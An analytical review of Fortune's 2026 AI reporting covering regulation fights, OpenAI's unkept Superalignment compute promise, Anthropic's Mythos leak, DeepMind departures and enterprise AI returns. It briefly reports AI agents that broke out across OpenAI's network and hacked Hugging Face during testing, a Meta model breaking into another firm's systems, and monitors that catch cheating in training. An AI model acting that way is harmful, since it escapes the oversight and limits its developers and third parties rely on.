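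Kahn's complaint about arbitrary treatment is harder to judge. In a news story of 30 June, *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government*, Kahn (2026) attributed much of Anthropic's trouble to its refusal to flatter the White House and quoted officials' insults at length. (The story dates the Pentagon's label to April, but his March edition shows it came earlier.) Herrera and Nolan reported that officials also had a security motive, because Anthropic had damaged their trust by making unapproved additions to the Mythos list. Without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell how much each motive mattered, which supports Kahn's demand for a statute whichever explanation is right.

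In the 2 July edition, *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, Kahn (2026) still called US policy "something of a mess" after the controls ended. Customers had learned they could lose access to an American model overnight, and more of them were considering open models, the best of which were Chinese. He mentioned reports that the government was preparing voluntary standards with the leading companies.

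In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, the edition of 6 August, Nolan (2026) reported on a federal framework under which developers could give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, which reportedly covered "state-of-the-art" models that posed a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either term. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objected to the secrecy. So did Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who feared an arbitrary and burdensome system.

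David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, had raised a similar worry in May. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) cites a Politico report that he told Trump voluntary vetting could become de facto licensing and a later president might make it compulsory. Kahn also dislikes voluntary vetting, but he would replace it with a law, while Sacks wants less government control.

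Neither the August framework nor a law like the one Kahn supports would fully deal with open models. The framework appears to leave them out, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. In July Kahn expected that within months some open model would match Mythos's ability to carry out hacks.

### A regulator that can demand evidence

On 1 September, Kahn called for a regulator that could compel AI companies to hand over evidence. His reason was that OpenAI had limited what the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident could examine. The company excluded its own response and the agents' earlier break-out across its network, and it denied the investigators access to the unreleased model that was largely responsible.

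The investigators' account qualifies this criticism. Wijk and colleagues stated that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their analysis ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's to 37, according to Fortune's news story *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The main problem was that OpenAI decided which questions the investigators could examine, whereas a regulator with legal powers could have set its own.

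Legal powers would not have recovered the missing logs, however. Preserving them would have required a rule, already in force before the attack, that OpenAI keep records. The agents attacked during an internal test, so a licence required only before public release would not have applied to them. Peter Wallich, a former official at the UK's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most existing AI regulation does not cover the use of models inside the companies that build them. Kahn's proposal for an investigator fits such an incident better than his comparison with drug approval.

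### Would rules cripple the industry?

Sacks makes two objections to a regulator. In October 2025, in an attack on Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark, he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Semafor). He meant that Anthropic wanted rules so demanding that smaller competitors could not comply. In August 2026 he added that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license drivers and register cars. Models would wait in long queues for approval, he wrote, while China would not accept the same constraints.

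In the 18 August edition, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) replied that other industries thrive under safety rules. San Francisco, for example, has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though all of them must follow food safety regulations. Kahn conceded that large chains probably comply more easily, but thought the public was still better off with the rules. He also repeated the sandwich-shop comparison, this time crediting it to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and noted that it was less true now that California had passed a law on frontier AI.

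Restaurants show that safety rules can coexist with competition. But opening a restaurant costs much less than starting a frontier AI company, and an inspector knows what a safe kitchen looks like. Tegmark told Kahn in 2024 that AI companies don't really know how to control increasingly powerful systems, so an AI inspector would have no comparable standard to apply. Restaurants also don't have to wait for approval of each new dish, and a wait like that would be closer to the delay Sacks fears.

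Kahn's second example was the car industry, where most people accept driving licences and vehicle inspections. These apply to drivers and to cars already on the road. American carmakers certify their own new models as meeting federal standards, and the government can order a recall. The example therefore counters the claim that regulation must create queues, but it does not support licensing before release.

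On the race with China, Kahn pointed out that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. That is evidence that a country can impose safety rules without losing a strategic contest, although the government directed the weapons programme itself and did not depend on private companies racing each other. He also cited Chinese laws on data labelling and AI-generated content that are stricter than American ones, but these do not answer Sacks's point about testing and approval. More relevant is a Bloomberg report he relayed in the 1 September edition, which said Beijing wanted proof that American AI companies faced comparable safety, disclosure and auditing requirements before it would begin substantive talks. This may be a negotiating tactic, but it casts doubt on the assumption that China will accept no constraints.

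Kahn's examples refute the claim that any regulator would ruin the industry, but they don't show whether a particular rule would favour Anthropic. Kahn quoted a more direct answer from Amodei, who said that many of the rules Anthropic supports exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. Whether these exemptions protect competitors depends on where lawmakers set the thresholds.

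### The administration, Hugging Face and the divided industry

The Trump administration's main argument against regulation is that the country would lose its lead in AI. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and that excessive rules could "kill a transformative industry". Bessent made the same argument about China in September 2026, saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. His argument applies to a slowdown and perhaps to long reviews before release, but it has little force against a duty to hand over evidence after an accident, which need not delay any model.

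Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Kahn and Forlini that during the attack, the safeguards on leading American models blocked his staff's requests because "analyzing an attack looks a lot like preparing one". Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own servers. Delangue was criticising safeguards that companies had chosen to build, and he did not address a regulator's power to investigate. But his experience is a strong argument against any law that requires stricter safeguards without an exception for defenders. It also complicates Kahn's view of open models, because Hugging Face needed the same freedom from restrictions that makes them dangerous.

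Experts drew different policy conclusions from this. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Kahn and Forlini that the United States should support open models that can compete with China's. Robert Trager of Oxford University expected governments to restrict open models instead, and said governments that did so would owe some protection against attack to organisations that could no longer defend themselves with those models.

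The heads of AI companies disagree too. In the 17 September edition, Nolan placed Amodei and Altman on one side. Both supported the slowdown, and Amodei also wanted independent evaluators and common standards, to which Altman broadly agreed. On the other side, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said the industry needed no new laws. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that companies already had good reasons to be careful, because customers would reject agents that misbehave and companies would be liable for harm. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security.

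Zuckerberg's argument directly challenges Kahn's claim of market failure. It is strongest when the victim is a customer, but Hugging Face was harmed by a test of models it had not chosen to use. Nolan had reported in August on a similar incident, in which one of Meta's models broke into another company's systems during a safety test. Liability could still deter such accidents, but only if the victim can find out what happened, which again requires evidence from the developer.

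The Canadian company Cohere took a position between the two camps. Its chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, told Nolan that "we absolutely need regulation", but objected to a few companies both building the technology and setting the rules. Cohere warned that coordination among the leading laboratories could become a cartel. Nolan cited a Wall Street Journal report that Zuckerberg, Huang and Elon Musk had used a similar argument when they lobbied Trump against an industry-funded standards body proposed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Trump did not proceed with it. Both a smaller competitor that wants regulation and large companies that oppose it have therefore raised the worry about capture, which Kahn's restaurant comparison does not address.

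The two sides disagree on whether China would accept comparable limits, whether exemptions would protect small developers, whether required safeguards would hinder attackers more than defenders, and whether the market already makes companies careful enough. As of December 2026, Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, although Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of one bill, the FRONTIER Act, in November. California has its own law and is considering emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

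## What its writers have reported about AI companies and their customers

Kahn and his colleagues publish most of their exclusive reporting on AI companies as Fortune news stories, and give their views on what AI is worth to business customers mainly in the newsletter. One of the news stories is also relevant to Kahn's argument against voluntary commitments, because it is about a safety promise that OpenAI made in 2023 and, by his account, never kept.

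### OpenAI's safety staff

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control superintelligence. Both of its leaders, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported Leike's reasons in a Fortune news story of 17 May, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. They drew on his posts on X, where he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and credited Bloomberg with the news that OpenAI had dissolved the team. The story contains no interviews and no reply from the company.

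Four days later, Kahn added original reporting in another Fortune news story, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). When OpenAI announced the team, it promised the work "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years", compute being the processing power of specialized chips. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it had never received anything close to that. OpenAI reset the team's budget every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity in between. The company did not respond to Kahn, nor did Bob McGrew and Mira Murati, the two executives he connected with the refusals.

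All the sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back equity from former employees who criticized it. Five sources said the team's shortage of compute had worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while one said the team had lacked compute from the start. The promise was vague, and one source said nobody had told the team whether it meant an equal share of compute each year or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI could have argued that it still had time to keep the promise, but it disbanded the team within a year.

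Other reporting supports Kahn. According to OODA Loop, a team member said the week Leike resigned that OpenAI had often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. That is well below even 5% a year, one of the readings Kahn's source mentioned.

On 26 August 2024, Goldman reported in a Fortune news story, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left. Her source for the figure was Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April. He told her that about 16 of roughly 30 people remained, and described colleagues "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. Goldman named eight people who had left, besides Sutskever and Leike, so a large exodus is credible. But only Kokotajlo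 vouched for the totals, and he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons. The next day, Goldman added a statement from OpenAI that it was proud of its record on safety. She also reported the view of researchers such as Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li that fears of AGI are overblown.

OpenAI said it had moved the work rather than ended it. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, in The Information, that the company had folded the team into its wider research division. Holmes saw possible merit in this but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Kokotajlo agreed that some of those who stayed could still do similar research on other teams. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company would focus more on testing models under development than on theoretical methods for future ones.

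Some technical safety work has continued at OpenAI, whose report on the Hugging Face incident describes monitors that look for cheating during training. Altman's enthusiasm for such work seems limited. According to Tech Brew, he told the New Yorker that his "vibes don’t match a lot of the traditional ...", though OpenAI would still run safety projects. In the 23 June 2026 edition, *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026), Kahn noted that OpenAI had hired Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, that month to lead a new unit on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. It is a policy unit, so it does not replace the technical research that Superalignment was meant to do.

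### The Mythos leak

On 26 March 2026 Nolan published two Fortune news stories about files that Anthropic had left open to the public. The first, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026), reported that Anthropic's web publishing system made every uploaded file public unless someone changed a setting. Anyone who knew how to query the system could retrieve nearly 3,000 unpublished files without logging in. Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, counted the files after Fortune asked him to examine the material. Fortune told Anthropic about the problem before publishing, and the company closed access.

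Many of the files were discarded banners and logos, but one was a draft announcement of Mythos. The second story, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), quoted the draft's description of the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic planned to give it first to organizations that could use it to strengthen their defences. The company confirmed to Fortune that it was testing such a model with a few customers. It blamed "human error" for the exposure, said its AI tools had not caused it, and described the files as early drafts that involved no customer data.

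Nolan's account is the best confirmed of these stories, because Anthropic acknowledged both the lapse and the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reported a day later that drafts circulating online matched Fortune's account, and Quartz credited Nolan with identifying the exposed data. Anthropic's limited release in April followed the plan in the draft. However, the draft was promotional text, so it showed what Anthropic believed about Mythos but could not establish how capable the model was.

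Five days after the first stories, another Fortune news story, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026), reported a second accident, this time involving Claude Code's source code. Two lapses within a week suggest a weakness in how Anthropic checked what it published, and "human error" does not explain that weakness.

### Google DeepMind's departures and delays

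Kahn's lead essay of 23 June was about two researchers who had left Google DeepMind within 48 hours of each other. Noam Shazeer, a leader of its Gemini models, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Kahn linked the departures to a fall of more than 5% in Google's shares the following Monday. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported the same moves.

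Neither man had publicly explained his decision, but Kahn thought money was an unlikely motive. Shazeer was already very rich, and Kahn, who had interviewed Jumper many times, believed Jumper would leave only for a better scientific opportunity. That would be worse news for Google than a departure over money. Current and former employees also told Kahn that the laboratory was bureaucratic and averse to risk. He included no response from Google, but he did give its defenders' argument that a profitable company with billions of users cannot take the risks that start-ups do.

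In August Nolan's sources gave more weight to money. For *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, a Fortune news story of 10 August, Nolan (2026) relied mainly on three current employees and one former employee, all unnamed. They attributed the departures partly to frustration at falling behind, but also to aggressive offers and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Their accounts don't show what motivated Jumper, but they make money harder to dismiss as a general explanation.

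The story appeared five days after Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations from California. Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June and still had not released it. Nolan counts three missed deadlines but identifies only two. Three engineers blamed a failure to prioritize coding, and one said Google had concentrated on protecting its search business and competing with ChatGPT. That engineer had long worked 60-hour weeks. More than 580 Google employees had also signed a letter against the company's Pentagon contract, and a group in London had started a union drive over its military work.

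Google conceded that it needed to improve in coding and agents, but it denied that power was moving from London to California and said that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) also described the model as months behind schedule. Semafor's *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* supports a remark by one of Nolan's engineers that Hassabis's role had been shrinking for some time. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the change to employees as a way to build on success and cited more than 950 million monthly users of the Gemini app. That figure reflects Google's reach, which Nolan had also counted among its strengths, but has little bearing on the delays.

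Nolan followed with *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune news story of 27 August based on figures from Zeki Data. The British firm used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of hires fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Worldwide, it hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026. One in four of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic. DeepMind did not respond to a request for comment.

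DeepMind was therefore losing its dominance in hiring while still growing. It would also have gained specialists in language models and multimodal systems, although Nolan reported a "net loss" in those areas. Nolan's report was based on Zeki's finding that 19.2% of leavers specialized in them, compared with 15.6% of joiners. But at two joiners per leaver, DeepMind would gain about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost.

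Google's models have since recovered. In August Micah Hill-Smith, who heads the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's best model trailed those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories. On 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as a cheaper model for complex coding and analysis. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked it third overall, behind one model each from OpenAI and Anthropic. On the firm's index of coding agents, Neon scored 59, one point more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and cost less than half as much per task.

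These results make "unraveling", the word in Fortune's August headline, look premature, though they do not contradict what the engineers said about burnout or Google's earlier neglect of coding. It is unclear how much credit the new management deserves, since Google said it had begun training Gemini 4 before Nolan's August story appeared.

### Why companies struggle to get a return

Many of Fortune's readers buy AI instead of building it, and the newsletter's writers have repeatedly examined what these customers get for their money. *Tokenmaxxing is over* (Kahn, 2026), the 28 May edition, described companies that had encouraged employees to use as many tokens as possible, on the theory that heavy users were the most productive. (Kahn says a token is about a word and a half, but it is usually less than one word.) The Financial Times had reported that some Amazon employees ran agents on pointless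 tasks to raise their totals. A Fortune news story of 11 June reported that Amazon had dismantled its leaderboard of token use (Herrera, 2026).

Uber said it had used up its 2026 token budget in four months, and Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, expected his company to pay Anthropic about $300 million for the year. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said on a podcast that the spending was harder to justify if the company could not connect it to useful features for customers. Kahn gathered these examples from other outlets and public remarks. They are good evidence that some heavy users were dissatisfied, but technology companies that buy AI on this scale are not typical customers.

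Kahn explained the poor returns with the "productivity J-curve", an idea he borrowed from the newsletter writer Azeem Azhar. When a technology has many possible uses, companies first spend time and money on experiments, so productivity may fall before it rises. Something similar happened when factories adopted electricity. They began with electric lighting, then replaced the central steam engine with large electric motors but kept the old drive shafts. Big gains came only after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. Azhar thinks most companies are still at one of the first two stages with AI. Kahn agreed, and added that the greatest value would come from rethinking what a company sells, and that new companies built around AI have an advantage in doing this.

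*Why is it so hard to get ROI from AI?* (Kahn, 2026), the edition of 11 June, reports on a Fortune breakfast in Colorado where executives mostly gave the same explanation for why returns on AI were hard to get. Bill Briggs of the consulting firm Deloitte said that many companies had put AI into existing processes without redesigning them. Manoj Bohra of the asset manager State Street thought it wrong to expect a return within a year or two, because companies first had to prepare their data and controls.

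Stephen Balaban of Lambda, which sells computing infrastructure for AI, disagreed. He thought AI was not ready for many uses outside software development, but expected that to change within a year or two. If he is right, redesigning work will not achieve much until the models improve. Ravi Kumar, chief executive of the IT services company Cognizant, had taken the opposite view in January, telling Kahn that American companies could gain $4.5 trillion in productivity even if models never improved again. Cognizant profits when companies reorganize around AI, so its figure needs independent support. Balaban's account explains why coding advanced first, but both explanations could be partly true.

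Wells Fargo reported the most specific success at the breakfast. Its chief AI product officer, Faraz Shafiq, credited AI tools with a 25% increase in new account openings. He gave no period or comparison group, so other causes, such as marketing or interest rates, could account for some of the increase.

Nolan returned to costs on 18 June in an edition that Fortune lists as *AI’s free-for-all era may be coming to an end*. Fortune (2025) had reported in December that companies paid between $590 and $1,400 per employee a year for AI tools, according to internal data from an executive who had discussed costs with more than 300 customers. An employee who costs $50 an hour would need to save 28 hours a year to cover the higher figure.

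Many employees report saving far more. In a news story of 7 July, Fortune (2026) cited a survey of nearly 12,000 frontline employees by the consulting firm BCG, in which 42% said regular AI use saved them about a day a week. But 66% had received little or no guidance on what to do with the time, and half were not spending it on other strategic projects. This fits the J-curve explanation, since saved time brings a company little until managers find a use for it. The employees estimated their own savings and may have overestimated them.

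### Productivity and jobs

A second explanation for the missing gains is that they exist but economists cannot yet measure them. In the 2 June edition, *AI may already be adding hundreds of billions to the economy*, Nolan (2026) covered a policy brief's argument that official statistics are not designed to capture AI's contribution to the global economy. This is plausible for benefits that never appear in a price, such as a better free service. It does not explain Uber's case, because Uber was looking for gains in its own products.

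Fortune has reported both readings in news stories outside the newsletter. In February, Ma (2026) reported the optimistic case in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, which said that US productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that companies were moving from investment to "harvest". A day earlier, Fortune (2026) had quoted Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, who saw no sign of AI in data on employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology stocks. Slok allowed that a J-curve might explain the delay, but said it might not.

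Later evidence favours Slok, though not decisively. In a news story of 27 May, Fortune (2026) reported that US productivity growth slowed in the first quarter of 2026. One quarter is a short period, but growth should not slow at the start of a liftoff. The same story cited a survey of about 750 executives by the Atlanta branch of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in which the executives perceived larger gains from AI than the researchers could measure in indicators such as revenue. The researchers attributed the gap to a delay before output rises, but executives overestimating the benefits would also explain it. The J-curve can account for weak results now and strong ones later, so no one can test it without a date by which gains should appear.

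AI can also raise economic growth without making anyone more productive, because building data centres counts as investment. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* estimated that this investment added 0.4 percentage points to US growth in 2025. Economists at Goldman Sachs put the net contribution at zero because imports offset it. Neither estimate measures what customers gain from using AI.

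The newsletter has been more optimistic about jobs than Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who predicted in January 2026 that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In the 27 January edition, *At Davos, CEOs said AI isn’t coming for jobs as fast* (Kahn, 2026), Kahn reported that few of the senior executives he met at the World Economic Forum agreed. He noted that Amodei had already misjudged how fast other companies adopt AI. Amodei had forecast that AI would write up to 90% of code by the end of 2025, which seemed true at Anthropic, but the share at other software companies was 25% to 40%.

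The executives Kahn quoted gave examples rather than a forecast of their own. Salesforce filled half of its vacancies internally in 2025, up from a historical average of 19%, as it retrained staff for new roles. Cognizant was hiring more graduates than ever. The accounting firm EY said that AI agents had opened a $6 billion market in tax work for medium-sized companies "without firing a single employee". All three companies sell AI or AI-related services, so they have a reason to reassure customers. Salesforce's figure doesn't show whether its total number of jobs rose or fell. Kahn challenged Cognizant's Kumar, pointing out that a growing number of studies suggest experienced professionals gain most from AI, which would weaken the case for hiring juniors.

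National figures have since become less reassuring. The US Labor Department cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, compared with 1.46 million in 2024, according to Fortune (2026). By late May the economy was still growing, but job growth had slowed "to a trickle", Fortune wrote. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, productivity growth should have picked up as hiring slowed, but it slowed too in the first quarter. The totals also cover every kind of work, so they don't isolate the entry-level office jobs in Amodei's forecast, whose earliest deadline is January 2027.
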